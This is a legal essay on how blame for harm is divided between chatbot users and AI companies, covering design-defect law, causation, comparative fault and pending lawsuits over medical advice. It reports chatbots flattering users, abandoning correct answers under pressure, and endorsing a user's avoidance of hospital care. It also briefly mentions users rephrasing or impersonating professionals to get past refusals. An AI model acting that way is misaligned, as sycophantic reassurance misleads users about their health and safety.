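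A user's ability to take care depends heavily on what a chatbot's refusal reveals. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a patient who is refused an answer cannot tell whether the system is unable or unwilling to give one. A patient who thinks the chatbot doesn't know will look elsewhere, but one who gets a soothing half-answer may reasonably believe there is nothing more to find out. A patient who has tried every doctor within reach, and then rephrases the question to get past a refusal, is in a very different position from Menlove, who could easily have followed his neighbours' advice.

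### When a design counts as defective

Gringras's argument about over-caution is ultimately about product liability, as are most complaints about flattery and false confidence. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*'s volume on products (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to show what the alternative was, and the court weighs the danger it would have removed against its cost and any loss of usefulness. This is the Hand formula applied to the maker. The tyre maker in *Martinez* lost because it could have used a safer design. Under European law, the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a claimant doesn't have to show an alternative, although doing so helps.

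In the United States the claimant must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a role-playing chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed her design claims to go ahead, treating the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, and not the ideas or expressions in it. Gringras reads this too broadly, as a ruling that chatbots are products. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the theory.

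That distinction would shape Ruth's case. If she complains only that the answer was wrong, the company will cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting a guidebook could not sue its publisher for a defective product. Gringras replies that the publisher printed someone else's words, whereas an AI company produces its own. Ruth could avoid this dispute by complaining about the design, arguing that the company built a system that assesses walls from a photograph without asking about the joists, in the same tone it uses for questions about paint.

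Often she could point to an existing design as the safer alternative. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and it restored the previous, safer version. Gringras makes the same argument about overly cautious answers, since doctors already receive fuller ones. But the alternative has to be safer for the person who gets it, and the answer a doctor receives is not always safer for a patient.

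Kim's results can show how the weighing might go for a less obvious feature. Compare replies that have links only with replies that have links and an explanation. The explanation made people 6.5 points more likely to accept a right answer, and 8.7 points more likely to accept a wrong one. Now take the wall again, with the same invented figures, and suppose that anyone who doubts a right answer pays for the engineer. Per user, the explanation saves

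0.97 × 0.065 × $500 ≈ $32

in needless visits, and adds

0.03 × 0.087 × $150,000 ≈ $392

in expected damage. On these figures, the persuasive explanation makes the product worse. For the leftover paint, where a mistake costs $40 and a decorator's opinion $50, it saves about $3 and adds about ten cents of damage, so it makes the product better. The percentages come from hard trivia and would differ for walls, but the comparison suggests that no single style is reasonable for every question. A company can usually tell from the words of a question whether it is about paint or a wall, so it could reasonably be expected to vary the design.

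### The same experiments as evidence for and against a company

An experiment showing that people cannot detect a fault helps a user's case against the company. If hundreds of participants came away from a flattering chatbot surer of themselves and thinking it objective, Ruth's lawyer can argue that she was no more careless than they were. The study also helps to prove that the risk was foreseeable, at least for products released after it appeared, and its comparison group shows that a less flattering version was possible. *SPINE* may do more damage to the company's defence. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies they examined in which the model gave way. If a company's logs showed the same in a claimant's conversation, the company would struggle to argue that its model lacked the correct answer.

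The company can use the research too. Kim's participants did better when they opened the links, so a user who ignored a working link to the right answer has a weaker excuse. Cheng's result and the earlier experiments on reading may excuse Ruth for believing the answer, but not for failing to call an engineer.

Causation is harder for a claimant to prove. The claimant must show that a better design would probably have saved them, not just that it would have helped people on average. In Kim's experiment, links cut agreement with bare wrong answers from 78% to 68%, so they would have saved about one in eight of the people who followed the wrong answer without them. In Bo's experiment, leaving people to draw the conclusion themselves would have saved about one in three. In cases about drugs and chemicals, American courts often ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk, because only then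 is it more likely than not that the exposure caused a given person's illness. Leaving out either of these design features falls well short of doubling the risk. In Cheng's experiment, flattery cut the share of participants who apologised from 75% to 50%, which doubled the share who didn't and so just reaches that threshold, but the experiment measured apologies in a letter after a quarrel, not injuries.

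A claim is much stronger if the better design would have changed the answer itself. The statistics about readers then matter less, because a court can look at what the chatbot would have written. Gringras notes that chat records are exact, unlike the memories of doctors and patients, and that anyone can rephrase a question and put it to the same model again. If the company has kept the old version, an expert could run Ruth's conversation a thousand times each through that version and one that asks about the joists. If the second version almost always told her to look under the floor, her lawyer would only have to persuade a jury that she would have looked.

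## How the loss is divided between user and company

Even if Ruth proves that a safer chatbot would have prevented her broken wrist, the company can argue that she should have called an engineer, and a jury may well agree with both. Most courts would then assign each side a percentage of the blame, but how much Ruth recovers under that split depends on which state's law applies.

### What a percentage is worth

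When a user and the company are both to blame for the user's loss, how much the user can recover depends on the US state. About ten states, including California and New York, have "pure" comparative fault, which reduces the award by the user's share of the blame, however large that share is. More than thirty have a cut-off, most commonly the 51% bar, under which users who are more than half to blame get nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply contributory negligence, under which users get nothing if their own carelessness helped to cause the loss.

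| Rule | Award if the user is 40% at fault | Award if the user is 60% at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure comparative fault | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| 51% bar | $600,000 | $0 |
| Full contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Under the 51% bar, a user who is 50% to blame for their own $1 million loss recovers $500,000, while a user who is 51% to blame recovers nothing, although no jury can measure blame that finely. Some states set the cut-off at 50%, so a user who is equally to blame also recovers nothing.

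English courts have no cut-off. A 1945 Act leaves the reduction in damages to the judge. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the reduction depends on how much the claimant was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. American juries weigh much the same things. Judges sometimes settle on standard figures for common mistakes. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal suggested taking 25% off the damages of a passenger whose injuries a seat belt would have prevented entirely, and 15% where a belt would have made them much less severe. Standard figures for unchecked AI answers would be hard to set, because the burden of checking varies so much.

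A rule for defective-product claims could help users considerably. Under a comment to section 402A of the second *Restatement*, a buyer's failure to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, is no defence to strict liability. The Texas Supreme Court kept a version of this rule in *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), though it still counted a driver's other carelessness against him. By that reasoning, users who simply believed a wrong answer would recover in full, while those who ignored a specific warning would recover only part of their damages.

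Many other courts compare all kinds of fault, as the third *Restatement* recommends, though its commentary acknowledges that buyers usually have little reason to suspect that a new product is defective. Chatbot users have more reason to suspect errors because chatbots are well known for making them.

### Misuse and known risks

A company that argues misuse may owe nothing if someone used its product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. In California, the use must have been so extraordinary that the court should treat it as the only cause of the harm. Lesser misuse is considered when dividing fault by percentage between the user and the company.

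Asking a chatbot about an illness or a wall is an ordinary use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, OpenAI reports that hundreds of millions of people ask it health questions every week. The terms of service may forbid relying on the answers, but people often break such rules, and a company that counts the questions knows this. A better example of misuse would be pretending to be a licensed demolition contractor to trick a chatbot into writing dangerous instructions.

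Assumption of risk is a separate defence against claimants who knew of a particular danger and freely chose to face it. Most states with comparative fault now treat such a choice as a form of carelessness for the jury to weigh. They keep the complete defence mainly for dangers that are part of an activity, such as a hard tackle in football, and for valid signed releases. English judges very rarely accept the defence. It wouldn't apply to Ruth, because she thought the wall was safe to remove. Even if she knew that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, she didn't know that this wall held up the floor. The defence would have some merit if she had read a reply saying the joists might rest on the wall and had gone ahead regardless.

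### When the company owes no duty

A jury divides fault only if the company is legally responsible for some of it. If the company owed Ruth no duty of care and its chatbot is not a product, she bears the whole loss even if she was barely careless. Her $1,000,000 claim is then worth nothing in every state in the table, which is why companies argue these two points so hard.

The companies' best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. It worried that such a duty would discourage publishing.

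The judges did not rule out other outcomes. They distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

In *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a Utah court applied similar reasoning to an online service. A car hit Lauren Rosenberg while she was following walking directions from Google Maps along a highway without pavements. The judge dismissed her claim against Google because the company had offered its directions to the public and had no special relationship with her.

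In *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), the American law professor Jane Bambauer similarly argues that courts should treat a chatbot's output much like search results. There are good practical reasons for this. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on many subjects, mostly without information about the user's situation, and a company liable for every careless sentence might stop its chatbot from answering useful questions. The user also usually knows best how much depends on the answer.

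Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues take the opposite view in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND report. They start from the ordinary American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, and see no general exemption for AI developers. The report is mainly about disasters, but the rule also covers smaller harms, such as damage to one person's ceiling.

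The comparison to a search engine fits a chatbot that lists three websites about load-bearing walls. It fits less well when the chatbot examines a photograph of Ruth's wall and tells her how to remove it, because it has written a new answer just for her. That is closer to what a builder does, and the free-speech argument for protecting it is weaker.

Courts haven't settled how to divide the loss between user and company. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product. But in *Garcia*, the case about the role-playing chatbot, the judge rejected the companies' blanket argument against applying product liability to software, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains. The judge also let most of the claims proceed despite the defence's free-speech argument, according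 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A ruling at that stage decides only that the claims can proceed.

A user can also try to avoid the product question by relying on section 311 of the second *Restatement*. Under that section, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably relied on it, and to others whom that reliance foreseeably endangers. But the claimant must prove reasonable reliance, so a jury that thinks Ruth was careless to trust the answer could reject this claim altogether, even in a state with pure comparative fault.

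### The lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters's claim is probably the closest to the situation of an ordinary user who followed wrong advice. Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His lawyers set out his account in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

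Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had seen several doctors and felt that they dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in 2024, at first mostly for general questions. In June 2025, severe dizziness forced him to abandon a sermon, and emergency medical staff examined him and thought he was stable. He alleges that over the following weeks ChatGPT's replies attributed his dizziness to a nervous system disorder, approved of his staying in a recliner, and indicated that his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots. His doctors thought it was caused by his moving so little.

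OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The company also argues that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification.

If the case reaches a jury, OpenAI could take much of its evidence of Winters's own fault from his complaint. People at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. In October 2024, a reply about numbness in his thigh advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His doctors later thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. That helps him prove that a hospital visit in June could have saved him, but it also shows how much harm resulted from his not going.

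He has a reasonable answer to most of this. Few laymen know that resting in a chair can be dangerous, and professionals had just examined him and let him go home. He alleges that the advice to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations went on, and that when he mentioned the church members' worries, the chatbot praised him for "choosing a calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path". If this is true, the chatbot undermined the warnings that OpenAI would use against him. He also blames the model's flattery, which experiments suggest can make people more certain that they are right.

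The choice of law could matter as much as the evidence. Winters sued in California under California law, where his fault can only reduce his damages. But he lives in Florida, which in 2023 moved from pure comparative fault to a rule that bars most negligence claims by plaintiffs who are more than half at fault. He most recently served a church in North Carolina, where any contributory negligence is normally a complete defence. If a jury found him 30% at fault, he would recover 70% of his damages under California or Florida law, and probably nothing under North Carolina law. OpenAI therefore has a reason to argue for another state's law, though a California court weighs each state's interest in the case and need not agree.

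Winters also argues that the court should presume OpenAI was negligent because OpenAI broke California's laws on practising medicine. If he succeeds, OpenAI would have to prove that it had taken due care. One of the two laws he cites, a ban on AI systems that imply they hold a healthcare licence, took effect only in January 2026, about six months after his embolism. The older ban on unlicensed practice was already in force, but to apply it a court would have to decide that a company practises medicine when its chatbot discusses symptoms.

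The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about substance use, and that an updated model began advising him in 2024. OpenAI said that he had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT does not replace medical care, and that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses.

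Both sides can use the early refusals. They suggest that Nelson had reason to know the conduct was dangerous, so OpenAI can argue that he bears a large share of the fault, which would reduce what his parents recover. But they also suggest that OpenAI already had a safer version and replaced it, which is usually difficult for a claimant to prove. The family also alleges that Nelson had told the chatbot a good deal about his substance use. A company that stores such facts will find it harder to argue that it could not foresee how the user would use its answers.

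CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that another claimant, David Rosenthal of Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He would find it harder than Winters to explain why he trusted the chatbot, because his doctor had advised him otherwise at the time.

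### Raine and the argument from misuse

OpenAI's fullest argument that a user was at fault comes from its defense against the suit by Adam Raine's parents, which concerns a suicide rather than a mistaken answer. In its court response of November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the 16-year-old's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The company also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

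The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI defended the filing, saying that the family had quoted only selected parts of the chats and that the court needed the full picture.

The misuse argument is difficult to make here because a company that prohibits conversations about suicide, and trains its model to respond to them, has foreseen that they will happen. Courts also judge a 16-year-old against a careful person of the same age and experience, not against an adult who has read a contract. The 100 referrals are a stronger argument for the company because they may show that the design included real protections, though a jury would also want to know what else was in those conversations. American courts have traditionally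 treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's carelessness, so causation may matter more than how fault is divided.

These cases have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other suits and paused them all until a judge took charge of the group. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raine family had opposed it. The order does not decide who was at fault.

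Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A user's carelessness usually matters less in such a suit, because the state is enforcing its own laws rather than claiming compensation as an injured person would.

### New rules in Britain, Europe and California

According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, there is no reason in principle why the English law of contributory negligence should not apply to AI harms. The statement emphasises that a user's carelessness can reduce a company's liability but never remove it. Its examples are a user who fails to follow an AI system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. The taskforce's draft had not covered contributory negligence, and the taskforce added it after a public consultation.

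The taskforce treats private users like Ruth more leniently than businesses, and Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* identifies the type of user and how far they verified the output as the key themes. Even the taskforce's driver on the tidal sands would recover part of the loss, whereas Rosenberg's claim against Google failed completely. The outcomes differ because the taskforce assumes that somebody owed the driver a duty.

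Establishing a duty of care may still be the harder point in England. Stevens & Bolton report that the taskforce thinks strict product liability arises only where AI is part of a physical product. A chatbot user would therefore have to prove that the company was careless, and then answer the argument that they were careless too.

The European Union has moved further from that position. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a court may reduce the company's liability, or refuse damages, when the injured person's own fault helped to cause the harm. The directive doesn't set a percentage or cut-off, so national courts will decide how far to reduce damages when a user didn't check an answer. Its preamble gives the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the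 damage.

The directive's preamble also excludes information, such as media files and e-books, from the meaning of "product". This could bring back the mushroom problem. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case under the older directive, an Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the tip and had a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. The injured user would reply that the software's purpose is to produce that information.

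California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law expressly allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, so OpenAI could still argue that a user should have checked the output.

The California law also covers people who "used" AI, so if Ruth's friend sued her there, she could not defend herself by arguing that the chatbot had acted autonomously. She could still try to show that it was reasonable to believe the answer, or that the company should carry most of the blame.

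### When somebody else is hurt

Now suppose that the friend, who did nothing wrong, suffers the $1,000,000 loss, and the jury assigns 40% of the blame to Ruth and 60% to the company. None of the cut-offs in the table applies to the friend, because Ruth's carelessness is not attributed to the friend. The main question is whether each wrongdoer owes the whole sum or only a share.

Under joint and several liability, which is the rule in England, the friend can collect the full amount from either of them, and whoever pays can then recover the other's share. If Ruth has no money or insurance, the company bears her $400,000 share. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so the friend would receive $600,000 from the company and might never collect the rest. California mixes the two, with joint liability for medical bills and lost earnings but not for pain and suffering. The new European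 directive protects the friend more clearly, because a company cannot reduce what it owes for a defective product even if a third party, such as Ruth, contributed to the harm.

If the company owed no duty, Ruth would owe the friend the full damages. A rule that shields companies from users' claims can therefore leave users paying for other people's injuries as well as their own.

Some of the pending cases involve people whom a user deliberately harmed, and those are harder for the victims to win. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a California wrongful-death case, a federal judge refused on 13 April 2026 to pause the suit in favour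 of a related state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge thought claims about violence to others and claims about suicide could end differently. Ruth meant no harm, so her case doesn't raise the same problem.

The closest jury verdict on blame shared between user and company concerns a car crash. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle whose owners were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not watching the road. The claimants argued that Tesla had let Autopilot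 operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

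The verdict shows that jurors can blame a careless user heavily and still punish the company for inviting the carelessness. Recovery also depends on who sues. If McGee had been injured himself, his 67% share of the fault would have limited him to a third of his damages under the rule Florida had at the time, and he would recover nothing under its present rule.

A chatbot company would point out that a car is undoubtedly a product and that Autopilot controlled the car directly, whereas Ruth read an answer and then did the work herself. She also had a whole weekend to reconsider. On the other hand, Ruth could not see her joists, while McGee needed no expertise to know that he should watch the road. In any case, one jury's percentages are a poor guide to another's, especially when the technology is different.

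### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the "cheapest cost avoider." Unlike the Hand formula, which tests one person's precaution at a time, this approach compares the two sides' precautions.

The wall example illustrates this, again with invented figures. Suppose 100,000 homeowners a year ask the company's chatbot about removing a wall. The company could spend $1 million a year, or $10 per homeowner, to make the chatbot ask which way the joists run, and this would cut wrong answers from 3% to 0.5%. As before, a wrong answer causes $150,000 of loss, and an engineer charges $500 and catches 90% of the errors. The table gives the cost per homeowner.

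| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss that remains | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Only the homeowner | $500 | $450 | $950 |
| Only the company | $10 | $750 | $760 |
| Both | $510 | $75 | $585 |

If only one side could take precautions, it should be the company, whose precaution costs a fiftieth as much as the homeowner's. But the total cost is lowest when both do, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one side gives the other no financial reason to take precautions. Homeowners could save $500 by skipping the engineer if the company always paid in full, and the company could save $10 by skipping its own precaution if it owed no duty.

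Comparing fault gives both the company and the homeowner a reason to take care. If the company has made its chatbot ask about the joists, it has taken reasonable care, so the remaining loss falls on the homeowner, who can cut it from $750 to $75 by paying the engineer. If homeowners generally call engineers, a company that skipped the $10 improvement would be the only careless party and would have to pay the remaining $450. In theory, full contributory negligence gives them the same incentives, so the argument doesn't show that the harshest rules are wrong. Those rules look worse once courts make mistakes, because a small error about the user's care can wipe out the whole claim.

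The theory also assumes that people know the rules and respond to them. Companies have lawyers and insurers who do, but Ruth was not thinking about damages when she picked up a hammer. The risk of a ceiling falling on her already gave her a stronger reason to be careful than the risk of receiving less in damages. Reducing her compensation for her wrist injury would therefore change few people's behaviour, though it might still be fair to the company and to careful customers, who pay for its losses through their subscriptions. The case for holding users financially responsible is stronger when they endanger a guest or a neighbour, who would otherwise have to rely on the user's conscience.

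Which party is the cheapest cost avoider also depends on the question. A company can see from many conversations how often its chatbot misjudges walls, which a homeowner can't tell from one confident answer. But the homeowner can lift a floorboard, and a patient knows which pills are in the cupboard. Once a chatbot has clearly asked for such a fact, the user can answer honestly with little effort, and should bear most of the loss that results from guessing or lying.

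## Proposals for changing the standard

Comparative fault lets a jury divide Ruth's loss, but the jury still has to decide how much care to expect of her. Judges and lawmakers could keep the present standard, require users to check AI outputs whenever the stakes are high, expect less care of consumers, stop companies from blaming users whom the companies' designs misled, or publish a list of steps that counts as enough care. Legal scholars defend the present standard and something close to the rule against blaming users. The other three are possibilities that nobody seems to have proposed for ordinary users in general, although each resembles a rule proposed for a narrower group.

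### Keep the ordinary standard

Under the present rule, a jury judging the user's care considers the chatbot as one of the circumstances, like the cost of an engineer or the time of night. The rule doesn't need to be amended when models improve, because a careful person will then expect fewer errors from them. If chatbots became as reliable about walls as calculators are about sums, a jury could find that Ruth had no reason to call anyone.

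Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a general case for leaving old rules alone. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, in a cycle Dickinson traces from the printing press through magazines and elevators to ChatGPT. Dickinson argues that early statutes tend to age badly because lawmakers can't predict how a technology will develop and because the largest companies have the most influence over the wording. Legal change should therefore be "rare, modest, and general". This argument is about technology law as a whole, and carelessness by users is only one small application of it.

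*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) comes closer to working out the idea for users. Herbosch considers people who choose to rely on an AI system and are harmed as a result, such as a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. If these users bore all their own losses, they would have good reason to be careful, and well-informed ones would favour the companies with better tools. But no company can describe every way an unpredictable system might fail. Herbosch therefore leans towards making developers liable even without fault, and reducing that liability in proportion to the user's responsibility. Users would owe more care as they became able to make better-informed choices.

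Under that approach, a company could shift more of the loss to Ruth by giving her useful information, such as a warning that a photograph can't show the joists. Herbosch also accepts that users can't verify everything, since checking every output by hand would remove most of the benefit of using AI.

The ordinary standard gives Ruth almost no guidance while she is working, and a jury applies it only after the ceiling has collapsed. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that courts dealing with opaque AI systems may reason backwards from an accident and infer that somebody must have skipped a precaution. Two users with identical chats could get opposite verdicts, and in a state with a 51% bar, one of them could lose the whole claim.

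Defenders of the standard can reply that juries have always had to resist hindsight, and that this is easier in chatbot cases than in most others. The saved conversation shows exactly what the user had read before acting, whereas nobody records what a driver was looking at. It would also help if jurors saw the months of correct answers that led the user to trust the chatbot. Appeal judges can make the standard more predictable, as the English Court of Appeal did when it set percentage reductions in damages for not wearing a seat belt, but only in cases that reach them, and most injury claims settle.

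### Require a check when the stakes are high

A stricter rule would require anyone who acts on an AI answer to check it against something other than an AI system whenever a mistake could seriously injure somebody or cause a large loss. Skipping the check would itself be a breach, however burdensome the check was. This rule would be easier to follow than the Hand formula because it depends on what users can see. Ruth can't know how often a chatbot misjudges walls, but she does know that a house is at stake. The rule would also protect people like her friend, who never agreed to rely on a chatbot.

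Court rules already come close to this for anyone who signs a filing. No author seems to defend it for AI answers in general, but Lidsky and Daves defend a version for accusations about other people, proposing to treat careless users like bad journalists. They argue that invented output is inevitable, and in some settings desirable, so the law should leave companies "breathing space" for it, as it does for certain human errors. The user is then the main person who can stop a false accusation from spreading.

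The comparison with journalists doesn't settle how much checking is enough. According to the Dallas Bar Association (2026), it is still an open question what counts as negligence when a person republishes something an AI system made up.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that perhaps the best argument for shielding AI companies from libel suits is that their output is a "first stab" at research, which the user can then take further. This assumes that users will go on to check the output, but Volokh answers that many will treat it as the final step. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but someone who favours mandatory checking could also cite it as the reason people need a rule.

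A flat requirement would become wasteful as systems improved. If a future chatbot wrongly cleared one wall in 5,000, with the other figures as before, 5,000 homeowners who each paid an engineer $500 would spend $2.5 million to prevent about $135,000 of loss. The rule would be hardest on people who can't afford a professional, since they would have to break it or do without the answer. Users also don't always know what is at stake. Ruth could tell that a wall might be holding something up, but few people know that dizziness can be a sign of blood clots.

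Lawmakers could meet most of these complaints by making the requirement a presumption. A user who skipped the check would count as careless unless they showed that no check was within reach, that the system was reliable enough on that kind of question, or that a layperson would not have seen the danger. But a court weighing those defenses would consider nearly everything that matters under the ordinary standard, so the main change would be that the user bears the burden of proof.

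When the friend sues Ruth, the friend normally has to prove that Ruth was careless, so the presumption would help an innocent victim. When Ruth sues the company, the company has to prove that she was careless, so the presumption would help the company. A legislature that wanted to protect bystanders could apply the presumption only to claims like the friend's.

### Expect less of consumers

The opposite reform would lower the standard for people acting outside any trade or profession. Its supporters could point to the experiments in which lay people struggled to tell good answers from bad, and to the many users who cannot afford a doctor or lawyer. They could add that American courts already make allowances for children and for adults with physical disabilities.

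No author seems to advocate a formally lower standard for consumers who use AI, though the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks private users are less likely to be at fault than businesses. An economic argument also supports a related kind of leniency, which leaves the user's duty unchanged but shifts part of the cost to the company.

That argument comes from Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. In their model, a company chooses an AI system's accuracy and price. A user buys a prediction, decides how much effort to put into working out what is at stake, and then makes a decision that may injure a third party. The user pays a share α of the damage, and the company pays the rest.

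If users know how accurate the system is, the best value of α is 1, which means users pay for everything. They then put in the right amount of effort and will pay more for a system that makes fewer costly mistakes, so the company has a reason to build one.

The result changes when users overestimate the AI's accuracy. They take too little care, and the price they are willing to pay reflects their belief rather than the true accuracy. The company then invests too much in accuracy if users overrate each improvement, and too little if they underrate it. Moving some of the liability to the company can reduce the total cost of accidents and precautions, but not always, because users who pay less for mistakes have less reason to be careful.

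How much the overconfidence matters depends on its size compared with the true error rate:

(q̃ − q) ÷ (1 − q)

In a hypothetical case, users always believe a system is two percentage points more accurate than it is. They would then fail to expect 20% of its mistakes if its true accuracy were 90% (0.02 ÷ 0.10), and about 67% if it were 97% (0.02 ÷ 0.03). The same overconfidence therefore distorts users' care more as systems improve.

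The model fits Ruth's case only loosely. Its users can think harder about what a mistake would cost, but they can't consult an expert such as an engineer. It also assumes a single company that sets a price for each prediction, but most people use a free chatbot or pay a flat fee, so the company's income hardly reflects what a collapsed ceiling would cost them. The model supports making companies pay more, but it doesn't show that a user who skipped an easy check was careful.

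A lower standard would also hurt the people whom users injure. Courts have kept the objective standard mainly to protect them. Under the lower standard, Ruth's friend would have the same head injury but no claim against Ruth. If the company owed the friend no duty, the friend would get nothing.

The most promising reply is to lower the standard of care only for users who sue the company over their own injuries. The *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment rejects a more lenient standard for claimants, so American courts would have to depart from it or a legislature would have to intervene. One could defend the change on the grounds that users who are careless with their own health impose no risk on strangers, and that the company chose to sell to people without training. The lower standard should still excuse users only for failing to do things they can't do, such as spotting a subtle error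 in a paragraph about drug doses.

### Deny the company the defence

The law could keep the user's duty as it is but limit who can raise a breach of it. If a company's design encouraged a user to rely on an answer, the company would lose the right to argue that the user should have doubted it. Ruth's chatbot cleared the wall without hedging or warning her that the photograph was too little to go on. Her trust made the product attractive to her, and it seems unfair to let the company use that trust against her after the accident. Obidzinski and Oytana add that a monopolist has no reason to correct its customers' overconfidence, though a competitor might want to correct customers' beliefs about its rival.

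In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains this complaint by comparison with a car, whose crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water remained, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the mistake, but they were relying on the information the designers had given them.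 Ruth's position is similar in that respect, although she could have looked for more information and had all weekend to do it.

Htin concludes that the law should not demand oversight that people can't perform. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. A rule requiring the doctors to verify its findings would be impossible to follow, so they would breach it just by using the system. In Hand's formula, the burden of precaution (B) would approach infinity.

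Htin would put the duties on the companies instead. The company that deploys the system would have to design the work around human limits, for example by making people record their own view before seeing the system's output, and train them in how the system fails. Courts would presume that developers were negligent unless they could show that they followed a recognised safety standard. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

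These proposals concern professional operators, and the training duty doesn't transfer well to consumers, since nobody will train Ruth before she asks an AI about a wall. That arguably strengthens the case for building safeguards into the product. Tschider likewise argues that a human in the loop can't make up for poor design.

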